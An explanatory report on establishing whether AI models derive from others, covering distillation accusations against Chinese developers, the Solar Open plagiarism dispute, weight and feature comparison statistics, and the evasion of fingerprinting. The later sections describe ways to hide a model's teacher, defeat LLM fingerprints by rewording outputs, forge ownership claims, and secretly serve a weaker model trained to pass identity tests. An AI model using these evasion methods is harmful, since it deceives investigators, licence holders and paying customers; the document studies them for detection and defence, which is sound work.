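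Anthropic made further accusations in September against developers including Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports both claims, along with an earlier statement by Moonshot that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes, not distillation. Access logs can't establish whether Moonshot's statement is true, because a company might collect a rival's outputs and still make most of its progress by other means.

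Developers' own documents can be more direct evidence than logs or behaviour. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and some describe using American models to create training data. The findings, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, show that the practice has spread from research into industry, but that alone doesn't establish how a particular company trained its leading model.

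### What governments did

US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026. According to a US official quoted in the Reuters report, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said covert distillation on an industrial scale could lead to sanctions.

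In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the issue in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also say DeepSeek used the outputs to train R1 and V3, which goes beyond the access logs in Anthropic's statement.

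Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the advisory's warning signs, which include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies advise providers to check customers' identities more closely. They also suggest varying the style of answers to suspected distillers, or quietly sending their requests to weaker models. Varying the style could make a student model harder for investigators to trace, because training on inconsistent text would leave a less recognisable trace of its teacher.

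Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which may delay new models from Moonshot and Zhipu, but the rule doesn't address distillation. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to the Reuters report, so the American case depends on how the companies obtained the outputs and whether taking them was intellectual property theft.

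## When similarity is evidence of derivation

If the model behind a product closely resembles a published model, an investigator may suspect that the developer built the product's model from the published one. The resemblance supports that suspicion only if independently built models are rarely so similar and nothing else the two models share, such as their design or training data, explains the similarity. An accusation against a Korean company in January 2026 collapsed within three days because the accuser had measured the similarity between two models without checking how similar unrelated models usually are.

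### How often a match is right

An investigator needs to know how often their method names a teacher that a model never had. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this happened with 10 of 54 models, a false positive rate of 18.5%. These were 5 of the 18 students whose teacher, GoogLeNet, was missing from the candidate set, and 5 of the 36 models trained from scratch.

At that rate, the chance that an accusation is correct depends on how many of the tested services really derive from a candidate teacher model. If an investigator tests 1,000 services, 100 of which do, and the method detects all 100, it will also wrongly name a teacher for 18.5% of the other 900, or about 167 services. Only 100 of the 267 matches, or 37.5%, would then be correct.

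If π is the share of services that come from a candidate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of matches that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table uses d = 100% and f = 18.5%.

| Services that come from a candidate | Matches that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 98% |

The same match can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how likely derivation was before the test. An investigator who scans every flower classifier on the internet should assume that few of them come from the teacher in question. An investigator who tests a single service because a former employee has named its teacher can start from a much higher probability.

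The share of matches that are right also depends on the kind of unrelated model. The false positive rate was 28% for students of the missing teacher and 14% for models trained from scratch. If all 900 unrelated services were students of missing teachers, 29% of the matches would be right, compared with 44% if they were all trained from scratch.

Because the test covered only 54 models, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. In the example, 52% of matches would be correct at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the 54 models share a teacher or a design and aren't independent tests.

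If 10% of services come from a candidate teacher, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.6% for 95% of matches to be right. To show this with 95% confidence, an investigator would have to test about 510 unrelated models without a single false match. None of the image studies tested nearly that many.

### Passing the supporting-set test

The supporting-set test doesn't reliably prevent such errors, because it rules out only a random classifier. A student of GoogLeNet or a competent model trained from scratch could pass the test for a teacher it wasn't derived from.

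An investigator needs to reject the hypothesis that a competent model built without this teacher would match just as often, and can test it by sending the same pairs to many such models. Chen and colleagues report the supporting-set test only for the 126 students whose teacher was among the candidates, so their results don't show how many of the ten false attributions it would have caught. It might have caught some if the misattributed models had given most images the same label.

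The comparison models should also share any features of the suspect model that could produce a match without derivation, such as its architecture. The 36 models trained from scratch had the same architectures as students of AlexNet and ResNet18, and the method returned "none of these" for 31 of them. So a shared architecture doesn't usually produce a match by itself.

### The accusation against Solar Open

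Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly, but they still need to know how similar unrelated models are. The dispute over Solar Open shows what happens without that baseline.

South Korea's government is spending more than 200 billion won over five years on teams developing "independent" AI models, according to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026). On 30 December 2025, one of the five teams, the start-up Upstage, presented Solar Open 100B, a language model that anyone can download. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, head of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed it was probably a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Such a copy would have broken the project's rule that teams train their models from scratch.

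In a report published on the code-sharing site GitHub, Ko compared the two models' LayerNorm weights. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers as it passes through the layers. LayerNorm puts those numbers on a common scale, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Ko reported a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two sets of weights and said that independent models with a similar structure should score about 0.38.

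According to ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*, the report also found that same-numbered layers of Solar and GLM were more alike than different layers of a single model. Ko took this as proof that Solar's layers came from GLM's. But if a layer's depth affects its LayerNorm weights in much the same way in most language models, same-numbered layers will resemble each other without any copying. Different layers of one model are therefore a poor baseline, and the same layers of unrelated models would have been a better one.

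Many news reports instead give Ko's figure as 96.8%, but they disagree on what it measured. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* (2026) calls it a similarity "in certain sections", while Park, in *국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박*, says this part of the two networks was 96.8% identical. Ko has deleted the original report, but a later re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, says the previous analysis rested on a cosine similarity of 0.99. This agrees with the 0.989 in Dong-A Ilbo, so 0.99 is the better figure for the central claim. The 96.8% probably came from another part of the same report.

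Both figures turned out to be ordinary. Another report, posted on GitHub soon after, applied the same method to Phi, a Microsoft model with no connection to the dispute, and found that it was also more than 90% similar to GLM. Upstage said that Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5 MoE reached 99%.

### How a shared average inflates the score

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

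Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so these lists point in roughly the same direction in any two models, related or not.

Pearson's correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average from its values before calculating cosine similarity. Here are three short lists of invented values. B is unrelated to A, while C is a slightly altered copy of A.

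| List | Values | Cosine similarity with A | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.990 | 0 |
| C | 1.12, 0.91, 1.09, 0.88 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

All three lists have an average of 1. Subtracting it from each value turns A into (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and B into (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The products of their corresponding values are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to zero, so the 0.990 similarity between A and B came entirely from their shared average.

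More generally, if two lists have the same average m, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, then

cos = (m² + r·s²) / (m² + s²)

With r = 0, a spread of about a tenth of the average gives a cosine similarity of 0.989. When the average is zero, the formula reduces to cos = r, so cosine similarity is a reasonable measure for weights centred on zero.

When the re-analysis recalculated the comparison this way, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, and the one for Phi was about 0.02. INTELLECT, which is known to derive from GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with that model. The Phi and INTELLECT comparisons make the result convincing because they show what the measure gives for an unrelated model and for a real derivative.

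The correlation of 0.01 is also what chance would produce. Each list of LayerNorm weights in Solar Open has 4,096 entries, and the correlation between two unrelated lists of that length typically differs from zero by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, had recommended Pearson's correlation for the same reason, according to Dong-A Ilbo. In Sim's *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*, the statistician Lim Sung-bin of Korea University suggests looking at the variance of the weights and the absolute differences between them. He says matching outliers would also be suspicious. If most weights are near 1 but number 812 is 4.3 in both models, and several other extreme values also appear in the same positions, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

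### Upstage's training records

Besides citing statistics, Upstage invited critics to a public session on 2 January, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. About 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched live at any one time, according to Digital Today.

The logs included the model's loss throughout training. A model that gave every token in Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 the same probability would have a loss of ln 196,608, or about 12.2. Fine-tuning a finished model normally starts at a far lower loss. A new vocabulary would raise the starting loss even for a copied model, but the loss would then fall unusually fast, because the copied layers would already be trained. KoreaTechDesk reports that Kim's graphs showed a high loss that fell gradually during training,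 while scores on a knowledge test rose.

The accused company produced these records itself, so they are less persuasive than records from a neutral party. Checkpoints are harder to fake than a graph, because someone who receives them can measure each one's loss, compare it with the log and check whether the weights change plausibly from one checkpoint to the next.

Upstage could have done the training it claimed with the equipment it had. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, using 480 Nvidia B200 processors and about 12 billion active weights per token. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight and token, that takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 390 trillion per second for each processor, which is well below the chips' rated speed. With only a tenth of the processors, the company's account would have been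 hard to believe.

Some critics had also suggested that Upstage built its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, by adding 45,000 entries to GLM's 151,000. Kim replied that the two vocabularies share only about 80,000 entries. This is a good rebuttal, because a tokenizer built that way would still contain nearly all of GLM's entries. But it doesn't rule out copied weights, since a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and retrain the model.

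Another of Upstage's arguments was weaker. Kim correctly pointed out that LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open's weights. Each of the 48 layers has two lists of 4,096 weights, and there is one more list at the end, which gives 397,312 weights out of 102.6 billion. But he concluded that the other 99.9996% were completely different from other models, and a comparison of LayerNorm can't show that. A small part of a model can also be good evidence if its values are distinctive. Ko's mistake was choosing weights that are similar in most models.

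By 3 January Ko had apologised. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes him accepting that cosine similarity between layer values is not enough to conclude that two models share weights. He had also claimed that Solar Open used most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that this was impossible because such code isn't public. But it acknowledged using open-source code to run the model and corrected the wording of its licence notice, so Ko's argument about code had some substance.

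### A similar score for weights that were copied

Naver Cloud, another team in the same project, faced a similar accusation at about the same time. Its model could process images as well as text, and outside developers compared its vision encoder with the one in Alibaba's Qwen. They found a cosine similarity of 99.51%, according to *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026). Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder.

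The two cases had almost the same score, 0.989 and 0.9951, but only one of the companies had reused weights. Most weights in a network are spread around zero, unlike those in LayerNorm. If the analysis covered the encoder's weights as a whole, a shared average can't explain its score, and two independently trained encoders would probably have scored close to zero. An investigator therefore can't use one cut-off for every kind of weight.

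The admission made the statistics less important in Naver's case. It also established where Naver's encoder came from, which can't be determined from similarity, since Naver and Alibaba might in principle have taken the same encoder from a third developer.

### When the weights are in a different order

A correlation near zero doesn't prove independence either. A network's internal features have no natural order, so a developer can rearrange them without changing any answer. Suppose a layer calculates 3·h₁ + 5·h₂ from two features. If someone swaps the features and the weights that go with them, the layer calculates 5·h₂ + 3·h₁, which is the same sum. Doing this throughout a large model would remove most of the correlation between its weights and the original's.

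HuRef, a method from 2024 that Qiu and colleagues cite, deals with this by comparing combinations of weights that rearrangement leaves unchanged. In a language model's attention layers, which determine how much one token influences another, two matrices W_Q and W_K turn the features x and y of two tokens into a score:

score = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)y

Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K affects the score. Take these matrices:

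W_Q = [1 2; 3 4], W_K = [5 6; 7 8], W_Qᵀ W_K = [26 30; 38 44]

Swapping the rows of both W_Q and W_K changes all four rows but leaves the product W_QᵀW_K the same. Multiplying both matrices by a rotation R also leaves it unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity.

A developer could also rearrange the features in x and y. To allow for this, the investigator can put the models' own representations of chosen tokens, such as "cat" and "river", into the formula. This produces a table with one score for each pair of tokens, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. The tokens must be in both vocabularies, but Solar Open and GLM share about 80,000, far more than the comparison would need.

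REEF, from 2025, compares features instead of weights. The investigator runs the same n texts through both models and records the features at some layer. They then make a table for each model showing how similar it makes every pair of texts, and compare the two tables. If K and L are these tables, after subtracting each feature's average, their similarity is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' tables of similarities between texts, and is 1 when the tables are the same apart from scale. Suppose model A has one feature, with values −1, 0 and 1 for three texts, and model B has two features, with values (−0.6, −0.8), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The numbers differ, but both models place the first and third texts at opposite points, with the second midway between them. Their tables are identical and their CKA is 1. Model C has one feature, with values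 1, −2 and 1. It gives the first and third texts the same value, and its CKA with model A is 0.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare two models' internal representations even if the models have different numbers of features. But two models trained separately on similar text may also learn that "the dog slept" is close to "the cat slept", so a high CKA score is weaker evidence of copying than matching weights are. Interpreting the score requires a baseline from unrelated models of similar quality.

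Checking a model against many candidate parents can produce false matches. Qiu and colleagues compared each model with every candidate separately and flagged it if any comparison was positive. With 50 candidates, they report a recall of about 0.1 for REEF. They define derived models as the positive class, so recall should be the share of derived models that REEF flagged. But their explanation makes sense only if the figure is the share of models with no parent among the candidates that REEF correctly cleared. If so, REEF wrongly flagged about nine in ten of those models.

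If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of only 4.5% per comparison would be enough to cause this. Similar models from the same family make the problem worse, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain one that closely resembles the target. Qiu and colleagues note that provenance tools usually serve as a first screen before more expensive expert checks.

### Testing for independent starting points

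One test of whether two models were trained independently compares the order of their features. Developers who train a model from scratch normally start with random weights. Two such models may learn the same feature from the same data, but there is no reason for it to be feature 812 in both. If one model started from the other's weights, many features will still be in their original positions.

The investigator pairs each feature in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, using each feature once, and counts how many pairs have the same number. They then shuffle the numbering of one model's features many times and repeat the count. The p-value is

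p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + all shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real numbering, the p-value is 0.001. The comparison comes from the two models themselves, so the investigator doesn't need a large collection of unrelated models.

If features were numbered at random, an average of one pair would share the same position, however many features there were. If 50 out of 4,096 features lined up, chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation, even if the other 4,046 had moved or changed too much to recognise. The test could therefore detect a student whose developer had retrained most of its weights.

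A low p-value rules out independent starting points, but both models could still derive from a shared ancestor. It would also be misleading if both developers had started from the same "random" values, perhaps because they used the same code and settings. Somebody can defeat this simple version of the test by rearranging the features. To counter that, the investigator can match the features using one set of weights and then check whether a different set gives the same matching.

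The correlation between Solar Open and GLM was an informal test of this kind, because it also depended on positions. The agreement was no greater than random numbering would produce. Nobody presented evidence that Upstage had rearranged a copy, and the training records suggest that it had not.

### Other shared causes

Two models can be more alike than most for reasons other than derivation. Different causes of similarity affect different parts of a model, so the right comparison depends on which cause the investigator wants to rule out.

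| Shared cause | What it can make similar | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Code, layer sizes, LayerNorm weights | An unrelated model with the same design |
| Training data | Knowledge, mistakes, relations between texts | An unrelated model trained on similar data |
| Outputs of a third model | Style, mistakes, token probabilities | Other models trained on those outputs |
| A common ancestor | Almost anything, including weights | The ancestor itself |

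Upstage's technical report describes a shared cause of the first kind. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. The team compared its design with those of several other models and stayed close to the "proven designs" of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. All use a similar arrangement of experts. In Solar Open, eight of 128 experts process each token, along with one that is always active. The team made other choices differently. For instance, Solar Open divides every layer into experts, whereas GLM-4.5 leaves its first layers undivided.

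A developer who copies a published design can end up with the same layer sizes and much of the same code. These similarities are evidence of influence, but the weights still come from the developer's own training.

### From a match to a breach

Showing that one model was derived from another rarely settles a dispute by itself. The investigator usually has to show more, depending on which rule the developer may have broken.

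To prove a breach of licence, the owner has to show which release the developer used, which licence covered it and which condition the developer broke. Two releases of the same model can have different licences, so "some version of Llama" may be too vague. Derivation may also be legal. Many licences let anyone build on a model as long as they keep certain notices, and the only fault is then leaving out a notice. In the Solar Open dispute, for example, the Apache 2.0 licence let Upstage use the code, so on that point the company only had to correct its wording.

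If a licence bans certain uses, such as classifying weapons, the owner needs evidence of both a suspect model's origin and its use. The use is often easier to establish, since anyone can see what a public service does. A fingerprint provides evidence that the model behind the service derives from the licensed one.

The required certainty also varies. Many civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim must be more likely true than not. A match that is right 37.5% of the time would not meet even this standard, but it could still justify writing to the developer to ask where the model came from, or asking a court to order access to the weights.

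Procurement rules can shift the burden of proof to the developer. In the Korean project, the science ministry judges originality by evidence such as random starting weights and a complete, traceable training history, according to KoreaTechDesk. A team that can't document how it trained its model may fail even if nobody can identify the teacher model.

The ministry's definition of independence was also stricter than Upstage's. Kim considers a model "from scratch" if the developer trains it from random weights, even if the design and the code to run it are open source. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry also expected teams to develop their own architectures, data and learning processes. Comparing weights can't determine whether an architecture is original enough to meet that standard.

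On 15 January the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for lacking originality. Teams could use open-source components but had to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data, according to The Asia Business Daily. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, but the ministry did not consider this because the explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun. A vice minister compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning experience, Bizhankook reported. Naver accepted the decision. A reused encoder can thus disqualify a model even if the developer trained the rest from scratch.

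Upstage stayed in the project, but it could have lost its place because of Ko's claim, which became public four days before the first evaluation was due to start. A rule about origin therefore needs a procedure for contested evidence.

### What a report should disclose

Anyone who accuses a developer of reusing a model should publish enough for others to repeat the analysis and look for mistakes. At a minimum, the report should include:

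- the exact model files, with their checksums, or the dates and settings of the queries if the model is available only as a service
- which weights or answers the investigator compared, why they chose them, and the results for any parts that did not match
- every candidate they tested, including those that gave no match
- the same measurement for unrelated models of a similar design and for known derivatives
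- the cut-off for a match, and whether they set it before testing the suspect
- the false positive rate, with the number of models behind it
- the other explanations they considered, and the evidence for and against each
- the code and any test inputs that are safe to release.

The comparison with unrelated models would have changed the outcome in January 2026. Other people compared GLM with Phi within about a day of Ko's post, and he could have done the same before publishing.

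Unless there is an urgent danger, the investigator should also show the developer the findings before publishing them. The developer may have training records, a licence or an innocent explanation that outsiders can't see. Ko later said he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, before checking further, though Upstage took only a day to present its logs.

If the finding turns out to be wrong, the investigator should leave the report online with a correction at the top. Ko deleted his report, and press coverage still differs on whether he claimed 96.8% or 0.99.

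## Concealing the teacher and what concealment costs

A developer may hide a student's teacher to keep attackers away, or to keep an investigator from discovering that the student breaks the teacher's licence. The same techniques can serve either purpose. An outsider who finds no fingerprint can't tell the developer's motive, or whether the model has a teacher at all.

The early studies of image classifiers proposed three defences. The owner can distort incoming images, retrain the student so that its features differ more from the teacher's, or combine students trained from different teachers.

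### Distorting the input

Fingerprinting pairs and adversarial images depend on precisely calculated pixels, so a small change before classification can make them fail. Chen and colleagues cropped each incoming image at random, keeping 85% of its area, and resized it to fit the model. Wang and colleagues deleted a random share of the pixels, classified the image three times with different deletions and took the majority answer, or a random answer if all three differed. A developer can add either step to a finished model without retraining it.

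Concealing the teacher this way makes the student less accurate, because ordinary images lose information too. Chen and colleagues tested cropping on 21 students that sort photographs into ten classes. Their method identified the teacher of all 21 without the defence and still identified 13 with it. Guessing among the seven candidates would identify three on average. Cropping lowered the students' average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%.

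Some students lose much of their accuracy with even slight distortion. Deleting only 2% of the pixels cut the iris classifier's accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%, and the targeted attack still worked 55.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker can allow for random deletions when calculating the image. An investigator could presumably do the same when making fingerprinting pairs.

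### Moving the features away from the teacher's

Wang and colleagues' second defence changes the student itself. The developer unfreezes every layer and retrains the student on its own data with this objective:

minimise the classification error, subject to Σₓ ‖ |W| ∘ (T(x) − U(x)) ‖₂ > D

T(x) and U(x) are the features that the teacher and the student compute for a training image x at the last frozen layer. |W| lists each feature's importance, which is the sum of the absolute weights that the next layer applies to it, and ∘ multiplies two lists item by item. D is the minimum distance the developer requires. A feature with importance 3 that moves by 2 contributes 6 to the distance, while one with importance 0.1 that moves by 10 contributes 1. Without the importance term, training could satisfy the condition by changing features that the student barely uses.

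A larger D moves the student further from its teacher but can lower the student's accuracy, so the developer can raise D step by step until the accuracy becomes unacceptable. Retraining the face student this way took two hours instead of the usual few minutes.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler version, which rewards distance without setting a minimum:

minimise (classification error − λ · distance), with λ = 0.000001

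The table shows how many of the 21 teachers they identified. They also made pairs from shallower blocks of the teacher, in case those had changed less.

| Defence | Pairs from last block | From second-last | From third-last | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 20 | 15 | 77.5% |
| Cropping | 13 | 11 | 10 | 72.3% |
| Retraining | 7 | 5 | 5 | 79.1% |

Retraining hid the teacher better than cropping did, and accuracy rose. But the unprotected students had frozen features, whereas retraining could change every weight, and Chen and colleagues say retraining may work like fine-tuning. A fair comparison would use students given ordinary full fine-tuning, without the reward for distance. The researchers don't report one, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 21 to seven came from the new objective.

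Seven correct answers is also probably better than chance. If the students were independent, guessing would get seven or more right only about 2% of the time. The five correct answers from shallower blocks could more easily be luck.

### A hidden teacher can still be a weakness

Wang and colleagues measured how well the two defences stopped the misclassification attack. The "pixels deleted" rows show results with about 40% of pixels deleted for faces and 2% for irises.

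| Student and defence | Accuracy | Targeted attack | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, none | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, pixels deleted | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Faces, retrained | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, none | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, pixels deleted | 51.93% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Irises, retrained | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

The undefended iris figure of 100% differs from the 95.9% in the paper's main test. For faces, both defences cut the targeted attack's success rate to about 30%, but retraining lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and deleting pixels lowered it by 7.2. A door lock that used the retrained student would be much harder for an attacker to open by posing as a chosen employee, but it would also fail to recognise about 19 more of the 650 test photographs.

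Neither defence did much against an attacker who will accept any wrong label. The retrained face student still misclassified 91.45% of the altered images. Some of these errors may come from ordinary sensitivity to calculated changes, which a student can have regardless of its teacher.

An owner who checked only the fingerprint would have concluded otherwise, because the test of Wang and colleagues failed to identify the true teacher after retraining, when its Gini coefficient was above 0.9846 for both students. That test is easy to defeat, however, because its images set the student's features to zero only if the copied layers stayed frozen.

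Suppose retraining added 5 to every feature and adjusted the last layer to compensate. The student's features would be far from the teacher's, and the zeroing image would stop working. But two images that had equal features before retraining would still have equal features, so a fingerprinting pair would still match and an imitation attack would still succeed. The objective of moving away from the teacher can be met even if the student still can't distinguish images that have equal features in the teacher. Real retraining changes features less uniformly, which is why it also disrupted most of Chen and colleagues' identifications.

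Hiding the teacher also gives little protection when there are few plausible candidates. With seven candidates and one image for each, an attacker needs four attempts on average, and at most seven, to reach the true teacher.

An owner can also remove a weakness without hiding the teacher. Rezaei and Liu's cap on feature values almost always stopped their attack, but it leaves the features of ordinary faces unchanged, so most fingerprinting pairs made from face photographs should still match. If a teacher was poisoned, rebuilding the student from the teacher's clean release removes the backdoor but leaves the teacher's family recognisable.

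An owner has to test separately whether the teacher is hidden and whether the inherited weakness is gone, because either can happen without the other. Even a student whose features have moved away from its teacher's still derives from that teacher, and the teacher's licence may still apply.

### Combining students of several teachers

The third defence is to train several students, each from a different teacher, and let them vote. An image calculated from one teacher may fool that teacher's student, but the others can outvote it. Wang and colleagues argue for this approach but did not test it. They cite He and colleagues, who fooled groups of models by calculating one image against all the members at once. Those attackers had full access to the models, so it is unclear how well an attacker who knows only the teachers would do.

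Voting should also make the fingerprint harder to detect. Suppose the VGG16 student labels both images in a pair made for VGG16 "heron". If the other two students label the photograph "heron" and the noisy image "gull", the service returns "heron" and "gull", and the pair doesn't match. An investigator might find weak traces of all three teachers or no clear trace of any.

The owner pays to train three student models and, unless they find a shortcut, to run all three on every query. They must also follow three licences and watch three teachers for recalls, though a backdoor in one teacher would normally control only one vote.

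### Language models with an uncooperative host

Most of the good results for tracing language models come from tests in which nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested Stemma assuming that the provider doesn't adapt the model or its interface to evade Stemma. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 149 language models with 13 kinds of modification, mostly ordinary ones such as fine-tuning, quantization and system prompts. The benchmark also includes adversarial attacks, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which uses it.

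*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies deliberate evasion of ten published schemes that let an owner recognise a model from its answers. The paper assumes that the evader has the model's weights, offers the model as a service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret test queries. It also assumes that the evader has no other model of the same quality, since someone who had one would have little reason to steal.

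All of the owner's test queries failed for eight of the ten schemes, as did 94% for EditMF and 65% for DSWatermark. The models remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers, as measured by their average accuracy on four public tests.

The abstract overstates the result for DSWatermark when it claims that the attacks can bypass authentication "completely" for all ten schemes. If 65 of 100 queries fail, 35 still succeed. Whether that proves ownership depends on how many would succeed on an unrelated model. If almost none would, 35 successes are strong evidence.

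Most of the ten schemes rely on marks the owner plants in the model before release, so they differ from methods for tracing an unmarked base model. But RoFL and ProFLingo, two of the ten that use a model's natural responses, also failed completely. Nasery and colleagues did not test methods that compare weights.

An owner can respond by accepting looser matches, such as a key word anywhere in the answer instead of an exact reply. An evader then has to alter more of the model's output, which makes the model less useful to customers. But an unrelated model is also more likely to produce a looser match by chance, so the owner risks making more false accusations.

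Another way to hide a model is to have a second language model reword its answers, as tested in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025). Without rewording, the identification tool LLMmap recognised each of nine small models in at least 18 of 20 attempts (90%). With rewording, its success rate fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model. The reworded answers stayed close to the originals in meaning, with an average similarity above 0.94 on a scale where 1 is identical. Rewording could still introduce errors, since changing one number in a sentence may barely affect the score. The provider also has to run a second model for every reply.

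A provider can't count on detecting the test instead of concealing the teacher. Kurian and colleagues identified the nine models 93.9% of the time with three chosen queries, and three queries look like ordinary use. *LLMmap* (2024) describes defences against such identification as inherently difficult, often with significant drawbacks.

Some results favour the owner. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports tests on three models in which its fingerprint survived every adversary, including one that reworded the answers. DSWatermark, the scheme that best withstood Nasery and colleagues' attacks, also relies on a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text. But the owner has to add the watermark before release, so it cannot help with the millions of models already published. A scheme's survival is also weaker evidence when its own designers chose the adversaries.

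Some copiers hide the traces poorly. In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew it after outsiders showed, partly by comparing answers, that it derived from an uncredited MiniCPM model. Fingerprints can therefore catch careless copiers even if they fail against determined ones. But if a service's host might be evading the test, a negative result is very weak evidence that the model is independent.

### Can someone forge a lineage?

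A false match can come from a dishonest accuser. *FIT-Print* describes a developer who registers a fingerprint that many independent models will match, waits for someone else to publish a model and then claims to own that model. Dating the registration doesn't prevent this, because the false fingerprint is older than the model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) had already studied such claims, including those based on fingerprints.

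*FIT-Print* tested the idea on three methods that measure the distance between models' behaviour, where a small distance suggests reuse. The table shows the results for models that classify dog breeds.

| Method | Independent model, honest test | Independent model, rigged test | Models really reused (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Zest | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
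| SAC | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |

With rigged inputs, ModelDiff rated an independent model as more similar to the accuser's model than the average copy was. Zest still separated the independent model from the copies, but by a much smaller margin than before, so the verdict would depend on the cut-off. SAC could barely distinguish copies from independent models even without rigged inputs.

To prevent false claims, *FIT-Print* fixes a target signature in advance and requires the suspect model's responses to match it, so resembling the accuser's model is no longer enough. The study reports that this blocked every false claim tested.

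The same danger applies to fingerprinting pairs if the accuser chooses them, because almost any competent classifier would match two similar photographs. A neutral party should therefore compute the pairs from the teacher's weights using a published procedure and try them on unrelated models before testing the suspect model.

A provider can also forge its own model's identity. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied a company that sells access to a strong model but secretly serves a weaker one, trained to pass identification tests. They call their method GhostPrint. The table shows how often the imitation passed each of three tests, with the figure for the genuine model in brackets.

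| Model served, and model claimed | LLMmap | Classifier of writing style | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 95% (92%) | 58.5% (98.8%) | 23.3% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 76% (81%) | 71.3% (98.6%) | 40% (96.7%) |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 80% (91%) | 64% (77.2%) | 60% (96.7%) |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% (80%) | 95.2% (99.9%) | 33.3% (96.7%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 6% (97%) | 96.7% (99.2%) | 6.7% (86.7%) |

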